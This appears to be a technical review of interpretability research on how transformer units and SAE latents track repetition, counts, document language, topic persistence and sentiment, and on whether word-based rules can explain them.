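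Hesse and colleagues propose looking for the inputs that give a unit its lowest value before ReLU. They leave language models to future work, but the idea carries over easily. Another approach is to examine a skip-gram rule's false positives, which are the texts that contain the right words but don't activate the latent. If "twitter" appeared repeatedly in those texts, the exception would be obvious.

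The SAE may partly cause the exception. Friedman and colleagues compare it to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one category among several latents. Another latent may handle Twitter addresses, in which case the gap is in the latent described here and not in the model's knowledge of web addresses.

### Counting rules

Skip-gram and absence rules depend only on whether a word is present. Friedman and colleagues also found a first-layer latent that tends to activate more strongly when the word "games" has appeared several times. They present this as an isolated example and don't estimate how common such latents are.

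A head can count repeated tokens even though its attention weights always sum to 1. This requires a position that absorbs the remaining attention, often the start of the text. Suppose this position has a fixed weight of 4 before normalization and contributes nothing to the head's output, while each "games" has a weight of 1 and contributes 1 per unit of attention. With n copies of "games", the output is n/(n + 4), or 0.20, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.50 for one to four copies. A latent with a threshold of 0.4 would fire only from the third copy onwards.

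The same arithmetic can compare two counts. If n supporting words each contribute 1 and m opposing words each contribute −1, all with equal shares, the total is (n − m)/(n + m + 4). It is positive only when the supporting words outnumber the opposing ones. Earlier theoretical work cited by Friedman and colleagues showed that a head could use such a difference to check whether brackets balance.

Local rules are poorly suited to counting. The copies may be anywhere, so a token graph would need a separate path for every arrangement of them. A skip-gram rule covers every arrangement but predicts the same firing for one copy as for five. The evaluation treats every activation above zero as a firing, so it would not reveal this error if the latent is weakly active after one copy.

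### A neuron that fires on any repeated sequence

All of these rules depend on particular words, but Foote and colleagues found a neuron that seems to respond to repetition whatever the words are. They searched their graphs for any token that appeared both among a neuron's firing tokens and in the context before them. They found many neurons that respond to repeated tokens, including this one, which fires on a wide variety of unrelated tokens as long as they belong to a repeated sequence of the form "ab … ab".

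A table of every case would need an entry for each possible "ab". GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, ordered pairs. (The neuron belongs to a different model, but a vocabulary of similar size would give a similar number.) N2G's trie also needs a separate path for each distance, so if the two occurrences can be up to a thousand tokens apart, each pair needs about a thousand paths. Skip-gram rules ignore the distance but still need one rule per pair. Even a simpler unit that fired on any token seen before would need 50,257 skip-gram rules, one for each token.

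The unit fires if the last two tokens have already appeared together in the same order. This description is short because it states a relation between positions, that their tokens are the same as before, without specifying the tokens. Exact-token rules cannot express this relation.

N2G's search for substitutes can't make up for this, because it replaces one important token at a time, and changing a single token in "ab … ab" breaks the repetition. The neuron should then stop firing, so N2G would discard the variant. It could learn only the pairs in its ten fitting texts, and more texts would add a negligible number compared with the 2.5 billion possible pairs. A poor score for this neuron would therefore reflect the form of the rule, however many examples N2G had.

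The evidence for this behavior comes from the neuron's graph, and Foote and colleagues say only that the neuron appears to be involved in in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. Testing it on repeated pairs of random tokens would show whether it responds to repetition regardless of which tokens repeat.

Transformers can detect repeated tokens with few parameters. An induction head, a well-known kind of attention head, attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. An earlier head first marks each position with information about the token before it, and the induction head then compares the current token with those marks. Its query and key matrices, which hold only about 98,000 numbers in GPT-2 small, make this comparison for every token in the vocabulary.

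### Rules between latents

Most methods for tracing a model's computation treat the attention weights as given. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still does, and notes that its traces omit how latents affect where heads attend. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues trace this effect in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), using essentially the same sum over pairs as Friedman, Bhaskar and their co-authors. They apply it to one prompt at a time, whereas the skip-gram rules are meant to hold for all texts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already traced attention scores to individual latents.

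One prompt from Kamath and colleagues mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier set of heads marks the first "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt", as expected of induction. But the heads that later attend back to "Sally" respond to it partly as a name and partly as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the latents for such names from the key side of these heads, the model suggested generic aunts' names instead, so the apparent copying relied partly on this category.

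*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that induction in Claude Haiku 3.5 becomes less literal with depth. Heads in early layers often match exact tokens, while heads in middle layers match translations, opposites or rhymes. In one poem, a head matches a repeated sound instead of a repeated token, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair of latents consists of one for their shared vowel sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after that sound.

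Another example from Luger and colleagues shows why rules about tokens can fail in later layers, even when they can link tokens at any distance. One head connects places that don't belong together. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, one of them wrongly. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In an ordinary passage about Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied latents for Zambia onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. A rule over latents can describe this pattern as a mismatch between two countries, but a skip-gram rule over words would record only a meaningless link between "Ivory" and "a".

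However, explanations of single examples don't always generalize. An early head in the same model attends from the last three digits of a year to the 1 in front, because the tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776". The latents involved suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

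The pairs also leave some attention unexplained. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the members of a category, such as fruits, from a list. They did without SAEs and compared the query and key vectors for items inside and outside the category. A single direction was enough for each of five categories. Swapping these directions between two items moved much of the attention from one to the other, but not all of it. (They also apply the method to how models keep track of which object is in which box.)

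Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights to find latents that should strongly affect attention in the next layer, and ablated them in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Ablating a latent that acted on the query side typically changed the predicted attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a comparable latent. For latents that acted on the key side, the effect was typically 9 to 37 times as large. Such a latent may not correspond to any recognisable token, so a rule about words could miss it even though its role is quite specific.

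Programs don't need latents, and a few lines of Python can express "same as before". *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* reports that the best programs for GPT-2 reproduced the heads' attention patterns with an average overlap of 0.69 according to its main text and 0.61 according to its appendix, where 1 is a perfect match. Later layers were generally easier to imitate, the opposite of the trend for skip-gram rules. But a program only predicts where a head attends, not what the head copies from there. Many of the best programs attend mainly to the first token, and deleting some of the heads they replace does about as little harm as replacing them. A head that attends mainly to the first token is easy to imitate on average, even if its latents depend on the rare moments when it attends elsewhere.

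Absence rules are the hardest to find with any of these methods because they depend on competition between positions. Kamath and colleagues can see negative contributions to an attention score but have to search for the important ones by hand. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of positions at a time, which they say hides competition between keys. No one seems to have measured how common absence rules are in models larger than GPT-2 small.

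## Units that track the language or type of a document

Some units are active through most of a German speech or a file of Go code and mostly inactive elsewhere. They don't depend on particular earlier words, such as "If" or "twitter", as the skip-gram and absence rules do. Almost any stretch of the document activates them, so a local rule can't reproduce them by storing a short list of sequences.

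### A neuron for German

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found neurons like this in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Their method, sparse probing, trains a classifier to recognise a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron's activation, so a high score means that neuron alone separates texts with the property from texts without it.

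Neuron 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model responds to German. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) recorded 10,000 of its activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, all from the European Parliament. They fitted an activation threshold to separate the two languages on 16,000 of these and tested it on the rest, where it reached an F1 of 0.97. This probe predicts the language from the neuron, while a surrogate predicts the neuron from the text, but reversing the direction only swaps precision and recall, so F1 stays the same. "The text is German" is therefore an excellent surrogate on this data. However, the test has equal amounts of only two languages, so it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on Dutch, or how many false alarms there would be in a collection with little German.

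Quirke and colleagues tested the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text. This raised the model's loss on German text (its average error in predicting the next token) by more than 10 percent, a large effect for one of about 12,000 neurons.

Part of this effect is direct, since the neuron's own output raises the probability of common German tokens and barely changes that of common English ones. The rest passes through later layers. To measure the direct part, the researchers ablated the neuron but gave all later layers the activations they had in a normal run. To measure the indirect part, they left the neuron intact but gave the later layers their activations from the ablated run.

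The indirect effect comes at least partly from what Quirke and colleagues call contextual n-grams. Neurons in late layers respond to a run of tokens that is common in German and promote the token that usually comes next, but only if the German neuron is active. In an invented example, such a neuron would respond to "Damen und" and promote "Herren". Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token sequences, but the researchers selected these because they depend strongly on that neuron, so the result doesn't show how many German n-grams work this way.

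A detector for "Damen und" would look entirely local. Fitted on German texts, N2G would keep only these two tokens. The resulting rule lacks a condition, that the German neuron is active, but this would hardly lower its precision, because "Damen und" rarely occurs outside German text. The missing condition becomes visible only if someone changes the German neuron and leaves the tokens as they are. Then the model predicts the continuation much worse, and no function of the last few tokens can explain why. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence that a unit depends only on the tokens in its rule. (The detectors also don't line up neatly with single neurons, so "Damen und" might involve several.)

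The model came to depend on the German neuron late in training. Around checkpoint 10, it learned nearly all of the three-token sequences and a surprising number of German neurons. At some point, 229 neurons reached an F1 of 0.85, but most soon fell below that, and ablating most of them made no noticeable difference. Neuron 669 had an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10 percent at checkpoint 100. Before checkpoint 30, ablating it had a negligible effect on the three-token sequences. A local rule could therefore have been a nearly complete account of a detector early in training and an incomplete one later, even though the detector responded to the same German phrase throughout.

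It is unclear why the model adds this condition, since it doesn't seem to improve its predictions of the sequences. Quirke and colleagues suspect that it reduces interference. A small model has to represent far more n-grams than it has neurons, so unrelated text can partly activate a detector. Requiring German would suppress many of these false activations.

### Programming languages, patents and mixed sentences

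Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. They think one purpose of such neurons is to distinguish between uses of the same token. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", for example, but a neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code. A token table would wrongly predict that the neuron fires at every "return" in other languages. A slightly longer window may not help, because the tokens just before "return" are often only a line break and some spaces.

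Each of these neurons matters less in larger models. Setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model and by 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons.

The labels are also only approximate. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, and the French neuron fires on French names in non-French texts. Another neuron separated the titles of scientific papers from other text with an F1 above 0.95, but when Gurnee and colleagues counted all its firings, less than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score much.

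SAE latents for languages behave similarly. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found them by comparing a latent's average activation in one language with its average in nine others, using translations of the same sentences. Ablating the top two latents for a language hurt predictions mostly in that language. But some latents track more than one language. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, one of the top two latents for French is also among the top two for Spanish.

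The same researchers tested whether the current token alone determines these activations by replacing the final noun of short sentences with its translation. The Spanish latent was more active on a French or Korean noun after a Spanish beginning than on the noun alone, while the latent for the noun's own language was less active. Both changes were larger in deeper layers. The Spanish latent was still most active on Spanish nouns, so its activation depends on both the current word and the preceding ones. Neither a token table nor a rule based only on the document's language would capture both influences. The test used five sentences per language, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

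Written explanations only partly fit such latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports how well a judge model could use explanations to identify the texts on which language latents fire in Llama 3.2 1B. Precision averaged 0.96 and recall 0.74 for German latents, compared with 0.93 and 0.43 for Korean ones. The judge therefore missed more than half of the texts for the Korean latents, either because the explanations were too narrow or because it applied them too strictly.

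### Measuring persistence

To probe for German, researchers must already know that it is worth looking for. Several groups have instead looked for latents whose activations change slowly, assuming that a document's topic or style changes more slowly than its words.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, first measured how long the signal from an ordinary SAE latent lasts. Let p(t) be the projection of the residual-stream vector at position t onto the latent's direction. The latent's persistence after τ more tokens is

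R(τ) = (E[p(t + τ) | active at t] − E[p]) / (E[p(t) | active at t] − E[p])

where E[p] is the average projection over all tokens. R is 1 if the increase that came with the firing is still fully there τ tokens later, and 0 if the projection is back to its average.

The control text joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the common topic. Median persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens in natural documents, but fell to about zero much earlier in the control. Persistence R declines roughly as a power law in the token distance τ, in proportion to τ^−0.32 in natural documents and about τ^−0.9 in the control. At these rates, persistence at 64 tokens is 41 percent of its value at 4 tokens in natural text and only 8 percent in the control.

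However, a latent can have high persistence but short reach. A latent that fires on the token "cancer" regardless of context would have a reach of one token. But an article about cancer uses the word repeatedly, so after one firing, another is more likely than usual for hundreds of tokens, and R(τ) would be high. The control doesn't rule this out, because mixing sentences from different documents also removes the repetition.

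Measuring how far earlier text influences a unit requires changing that text while keeping the later text fixed. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, did this for an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state from word to word. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and replaced the first part of each with random passages from elsewhere in the novel. They then counted how many words of the unchanged second part it took for the difference in a unit's activation to halve. The difference halved in fewer than three words for about 70 percent of the 635 units, and took more than seven words for about 13 percent. When a full stop separated the two parts, most units hardly depended on the earlier text, so they were not tracking the type of document from one sentence to the next.

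### Latents with a learned memory

Luo and colleagues then built persistence into the SAE. In a Persistent SAE, each latent has a state h that combines its previous value with the current activation a:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

The SAE reconstructs the model's vector from h instead of a. Each latent has its own λ, which training adjusts to improve the reconstruction. If the latent doesn't fire again, a share λⁿ of its state remains after n tokens. The state's half-life is therefore ln 0.5 / ln λ tokens, which makes the values of λ easier to interpret:

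| Where the value occurs | λ | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Median latent, Pythia-160M (range over training lengths) | 0.122 to 0.151 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Median latent, Pythia-12B | 0.338 | 0.64 |
| 95th percentile, Pythia-12B | 0.622 | 1.5 |
| Slowest published example, Pythia-160M | 0.703 | 2.0 |
| Slowest published example, Gemma 2 2B | 0.918 | 8.1 |
| Highest value the design allows | 0.999 | 693 |

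Most latents are fast, and a small fraction are slower. Even the published "slow" examples decay quickly. The slowest one in Gemma responds to cosmology, and its state falls to 1.4 percent of its value after 50 tokens without new firings. Three of the five slow examples from Pythia-160M have half-lives of about 0.7 tokens. The paper lists these among the slowest 1 percent, but their λ values are below the 95th percentile it gives for that model.

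A short half-life doesn't mean a latent is local, either, because a(t) can depend on earlier text through attention. A latent that fires on every token of a German document needs no memory of its own, so its λ could be close to zero. λ measures how much carrying a latent's activation over to later tokens helps the reconstruction. For ordinary SAEs, the benefit is small, since adding each latent's activation from the previous token removed less than 1 percent of the remaining error.

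The slow latents still carry information about the document. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token. Choosing the latents with the highest λ worked nearly as well as choosing them using the subject labels. The information is in the accumulated state more than in single activations. In one sequence made from four subjects, similarity on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects for the slow latents' states, but only 0.03 higher for their activations.

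Other published slow latents include ones for weather and climate, population studies of cancer, and ethnic conflict. Explanations written by a language model fit slow latents less well than fast ones, with average scores of 0.84 against 0.93 in Pythia and 0.79 against 0.89 in Gemma. But these scores concern the activation at each token, so they don't measure whether an explanation fits the state.

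### Fixed groups, predictions and averages

Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve a fixed share of the latents for slow information. They assume that high-level properties stay nearly the same from one token to the next, whereas grammar and word choice change quickly. During training, an extra loss term applies to the first 20 percent of the latents. If zᵢ(t) is the vector of these latents at position t of text i, and s is cosine similarity, the main part of the term is

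−log( exp s(zᵢ(t), zᵢ(t − 1)) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ(t), zⱼ(t − 1)) )

This is small when zᵢ(t) resembles the vector at the previous token of the same text more than it resembles vectors from other texts. The comparison with other texts prevents a trivial solution in which the latents never change.

Bhalla and colleagues joined four texts end to end: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active latents changed where one text ended and the next began, and had labels such as "Historical literature and academic writing". Some stayed active into the next, unrelated text, perhaps because the model still carried information from the previous one. When the loss compared each token with a random one up to about 25 positions back, instead of the one just before it, the latents became better indicators of which passage a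 token came from and worse indicators of its part of speech.

Reserving latents for slow information doesn't guarantee that they will be slow. When Luo and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs themselves, R(τ) did not clearly separate the two groups of latents. On Pythia-160M, the supposedly slow group changed more abruptly than the other, scoring 0.18 against 0.11 on a measure of the largest jumps between tokens. On the same model, Bhalla and colleagues had found 0.09 for the slow group and 0.17 for the other.

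In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) divide each activation vector, rather than the set of latents, into a part that the earlier vectors predict and a part that is new at the current token. They argue that ordinary SAEs implicitly treat tokens as independent, although the vectors of the 500 preceding tokens can account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the current token's vector. Some of that is automatic, because 500 random directions would account for about 22 percent on average in a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B.

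The predictable part tracks the events of a story and the turns of a conversation, so it contains the kind of information that a document-level unit would need. But it is dense, which makes it hard to pick out single units to explain. In the versions that Luo and colleagues trained, the combined code had about 2,700 nonzero entries per token for Pythia and 3,700 for Gemma, only 20 of which came from the new part.

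The simplest approach is to average activations across tokens before training the SAE. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) represent each turn of a conversation by the mean of its residual-stream vectors. They assume that broad properties affect many positions and so remain in the average, while details of single tokens largely cancel out. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, their latents correspond to the topic, style and format of a turn, such as enthusiastic explanations of technical subjects or outlines with Roman numerals.

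One latent has a more surprising label, "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". It fired on an answer that gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The labels of the ordinary SAE's latents referred only to digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate such contrasts, and a language model wrote each label from the latent's 25 strongest examples. If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a latent that responds to all such puzzles could easily get the same label.

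### Would a bag of words be enough?

Many of these units might need reach but hardly any abstraction. A bag-of-words rule is a good way to think about this. It gives each token a weight w, adds up the weights over a long window without regard to order, and predicts a firing if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

w(xₜ₋ₙ₊₁) + … + w(xₜ) > θ

Like a local token rule, it uses only exact tokens, but it doesn't have to store every combination of them.

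For languages, such a rule could be short. As a made-up example, suppose a list of common German words accounts for 30 percent of the tokens in German text and 1 percent in English text, where words like "die" and "war" also occur. The rule predicts that the unit fires if at least two of the last 20 tokens are on the list. If tokens were independent, it would predict firing at 99.2 percent of positions in German text and 1.7 percent in English text. The coverage problem hardly arises, because the same few words keep coming back.

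Nobody seems to have fitted a rule like this to the German neuron or to a slow latent, but a few experiments come close. Quirke and colleagues checked their three-token sequences by placing each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. The sequences they kept still depended on the German neuron, so the neuron must have been active on a string of German tokens with no grammar or overall meaning, as a bag-of-words rule would predict.

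In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-specific units in Llama and Gemma models depend on word order. They identified the units most specific to each of many languages, shuffled the words within every sentence, and identified the units again. They measured overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap was often above 0.7, which means that two sets of equal size share at least 82 percent of their members. This is weak evidence that the units treat text as a bag of words, because a single Thai character is enough to recognise Thai. Languages that share the Latin alphabet are a harder test, and for several of them the overlap between SAE latents was lower, so some of those latents may depend on word order.

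The neurons that don't depend on word order seem to matter more for the model's predictions. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the Hindi neurons that stayed in the set after shuffling multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.79. Zeroing those that dropped out of the set multiplied it by only 1.08, about as much as zeroing random neurons.

Changing the script had a much larger effect than changing the order. When Verma and colleagues converted the same sentences to Latin letters, the overlap with the original units was usually below 0.3, and there was almost no overlap with the units for English. A unit that responds to Hindi only in its usual script is less abstract than the label "Hindi" suggests. It behaves much like a list of tokens that leaves out the romanised words. Still, at an overlap of 0.3, two sets of equal size share 46 percent of their members. The neurons in both sets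 carried more information about grammar and language family, so some of them may be more abstract.

Poor understanding of the romanised text doesn't fully explain the low overlap, because the larger models could translate it reasonably well. But *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) argues that models rarely encounter romanised text, so romanising a text makes it less natural as well as changing its script. The paper uses Serbian for a cleaner comparison, because people ordinarily write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

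Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words in the first part of each sentence instead of replacing them, and most of the LSTM's units took about as long to recover as before. They concluded that the units mainly depend on which words are present. A small group of units, nearly all slow, recovered faster after shuffling than after replacement, and the researchers suggest that these units need coherent text.

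The opposite reading is at least as plausible. If a unit depended only on which words were present, shuffling them would not affect it, and there would be nothing to recover from. A slow unit that mainly retains the words themselves should recover faster after shuffling, since both versions contain the same words. The comparison is less useful for fast units, because the earlier text stops affecting them almost immediately either way. The size of the difference at the start of the unchanged text would be more informative than the time it takes to halve.

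A bag of words would still fail for some document-level units. A code neuron that is inactive inside comments depends on where each comment starts and ends, and a bag of words discards word order. Reproducing the Spanish latent's response to a French noun would require extra weight on the current word, which would be easy to add. Topics are harder to match than languages because their vocabulary is larger. A rule for cosmology needs a long list of technical terms, and it would miss a passage that describes the early universe in everyday words. If the cosmology latent fires on that passage, it responds to something more abstract than the list.

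The supposed latent for wrong answers would be the clearest case. Changing "95" to "88" corrects the answer but leaves almost every word in place, so a bag-of-words rule would give nearly the same total unless its weights were fitted to those two numbers. A latent that tracks errors should become much less active, while one that only responds to digit puzzles should hardly change.

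## Units that track sentiment

Sentiment, like language or topic, is a property of a whole passage, and it is a good test for bag-of-words rules. People use a fairly small set of common words to praise and complain, so a rule that adds up points for words like "great" and "dull" should predict sentiment fairly well. Researchers have found units that track sentiment in several models, but they have mostly compared these units with human labels rather than with a word list.

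### The sentiment neuron

In the best-known case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). The network learned to predict the next byte of text (usually one character in English) without sentiment labels. Its state has 4,096 neurons.

To find out what this state contained, the researchers recorded it at the end of each labelled review and trained a linear classifier on it. They added an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero. According to OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, and one of them was highly predictive of sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this neuron alone gave the right label 92.30 percent of the time, compared with 92.88 percent for the classifier with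 all 4,096 neurons.

The neuron also affects what the model writes. When Radford and colleagues held it at 1, the model wrote reviews like "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it wrote complaints such as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative samples still contained praise, such as "Great little item." The researchers suggest that this reflects the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

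None of this shows that the neuron does more than a word list. A classifier that gives weights to runs of up to three words had already reached 91.87 percent accuracy on the same IMDB reviews. It predicts the label rather than the neuron, but the error rates limit how often the two can disagree. The thresholded neuron is wrong on 7.70 percent of the reviews and the classifier on 8.13 percent. Because there are only two possible labels, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen on at most 15.83 percent of the reviews. They therefore agree on at least 84 percent. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 85 percent, and the true figure is probably higher because some reviews are hard for both.

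On a larger set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using the 500,000 most common n-grams was slightly more accurate than one using the network's full state (95.64 versus 95.22 percent). N-grams predict the labels so well that label accuracy is a poor test of whether a sentiment unit tracks anything beyond words.

### A sentiment direction in transformers

In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024; first titled *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for something similar in transformers. They found a direction in the residual stream that runs from negative to positive sentiment. The direction need not match any neuron or SAE latent, but a token's projection onto it is a single number, so one can try to explain it like any other unit.

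The sentiment direction was fitted to adjectives in a template that begins "I thought this movie was", using several methods. One sorts the adjectives' vectors into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. Another trains a linear classifier to separate positive adjectives from negative ones. A third searches for the direction that has the largest effect on the model's answer. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine similarities between the three resulting directions ranged from 0.82 to 0.95.

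To test whether the model uses the direction, they took two texts with opposite sentiment and transferred only the projection from one to the other. If d is the direction, with length 1, and h and h* are the vectors at the same position in the two texts, the new vector is

h′ = h + ((h* − h) · d) d

The table shows how often this reversed the model's preference between positive and negative answers, for the best layer of Pythia-1.4B. The second column gives results for phrases from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

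| How they found the direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest effect | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Linear classifier | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The 100 percent result is partly due to the search, which optimised for this effect on the same template. The 53.5 percent result is more impressive, since the search never used real reviews. The other two methods did much worse on those reviews, so a direction can separate positive words from negative ones without being the one that has the most effect on the model.

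Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B. They tested only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the direction lowered it to 57 percent on IMDB reviews and 62 percent on Treebank reviews, where guessing would give 50. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on the Treebank reviews, so the selection doesn't explain the drop.

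Other experiments found weaker effects. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions from two small Qwen models. A classifier that used only the projections onto these directions recognised the sentiment of tweets with 89 to 91 percent accuracy. But removing the directions lowered the models' accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than removing random directions, when both removals changed the activations by the same amount. On film reviews, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment changed only one layer, so its result is compatible with the larger effect of changing every layer. Still, it shows that a model may make little use of information that is easy to read from its activations.

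A single direction also leaves out much of the difference between favourable and unfavourable texts. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had a language model write positive and negative accounts of 221 events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation, in four tones and for four audiences. The direction shared by all these pairs typically accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared difference between the two versions. Part of the remainder depended on tone and audience. A word list that reproduced the shared direction perfectly would miss the entire remainder.

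### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The projection is large on words like "incredible" and "horrible", and also at commas, full stops and some nouns, where Tigges and colleagues found that the models gather sentiment for later use. They tested this on short stories in which, for example, Jack loves parties, another character hates them, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". They kept the attention weights fixed and replaced the values that attention copies from certain positions with those from a version of the story in which the characters' tastes were reversed.

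Swapping the phrases about the characters' tastes reduced the model's preference for the right kind of word by 38 percent. Swapping only the commas and full stops reduced it by almost as much, 37 percent, and swapping every position reduced it by 75 percent. Punctuation mattered more relative to the phrases when irrelevant text came in between. The effect of the full stops was 0.29 times that of the phrases with no extra text, and 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

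Commas also carry sentiment information in real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy on the Treebank from 100 to 82 percent, almost half of the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the whole vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy to 81 percent. For this task, nearly all the useful information at commas seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

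### A word list on four short texts

A list that gives "great" +1, "dull" −1 and every other token 0 is enough to show where such rules go wrong. The first rule in the table uses only the current token, and the second adds up all the scores so far. The last column assumes an ideal sentiment unit, whose sign matches a reader's judgement of the text up to that point.

| Text so far | Current token | Running total | Sentiment unit |
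|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was great | +1 | +1 | positive |
| The acting was not great | +1 | +1 | negative |
| The plot was dull but the acting was great | +1 | 0 | positive |
| The plot was dull but the acting was great, | 0 | 0 | positive |

Both rules get the plain sentence right. They get the negated one wrong because the list has no entry for "not great". Adding one would fix this sentence, but "hardly great" and "not all that great" would need their own entries. This is the coverage problem again, and a longer list reduces it.

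In the sentence with "but", the running total is zero because the two opinions cancel out. Readers usually give more weight to what follows "but", and a rule could imitate this by doubling the scores of the words after it. The current-token rule gives the right answer for this sentence only because the text ends on "great".

The current-token rule fails at the comma whatever score it gives commas, because the same comma can follow praise or criticism. A running total of word scores fixes this, since it is still +1 at the comma after "The acting was great". (In the table, the total is zero at the comma only because of the earlier "dull".) A sentiment unit that is active at commas therefore draws on earlier tokens, but it could still be adding up the scores of particular words.

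### Negation and irony

In later layers, the sentiment direction reflects negation. In the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", GPT-2 small's first layers place "fail" and "doubt" on the negative side and "like" on the positive side, and later layers reverse all three. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 such examples using the direction found by clustering. In 96 percent of them, the sign at the negated word changed between the first and tenth layers. A fixed score for each word can't reproduce this change, but a local rule might, because in this text the negating word comes just before the word it negates, and an n-gram table could store "never fail".

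Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, found a similar division between layers. The effect of swapping a sentiment word's activations varied little with the surrounding sentence in layers 0 to 3, but much more in later layers. Simple negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in the last layer. However, Hatua measured these effects with a classifier on the last layer, which may bias the results towards late layers. The sarcasm examples also replaced "Perfect, amazing weather" with "Perfect, decent weather", so they tested a word change rather than the difference between ironic and sincere praise.

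Models may handle negation with separate latents. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) compared sentences containing "not", such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight", with the same sentences without it. In each of three models, steering with a single SAE latent was enough to add or remove negation in translations from several languages. A later layer could combine such a latent with the sentiment of the negated word, but the study did not cover sentiment.

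A test for irony has to keep the words the same while changing the situation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Emo-H2A*, while building a robot whose face follows a language model's internal state. They put the same positive remark after either a bad event, which made it sarcastic, or a good one, which made it sincere. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentiment they read from Qwen2.5-0.5B was lower in the sarcastic version, by 0.19 at the end of the text and by 0.22 at the main positive word.

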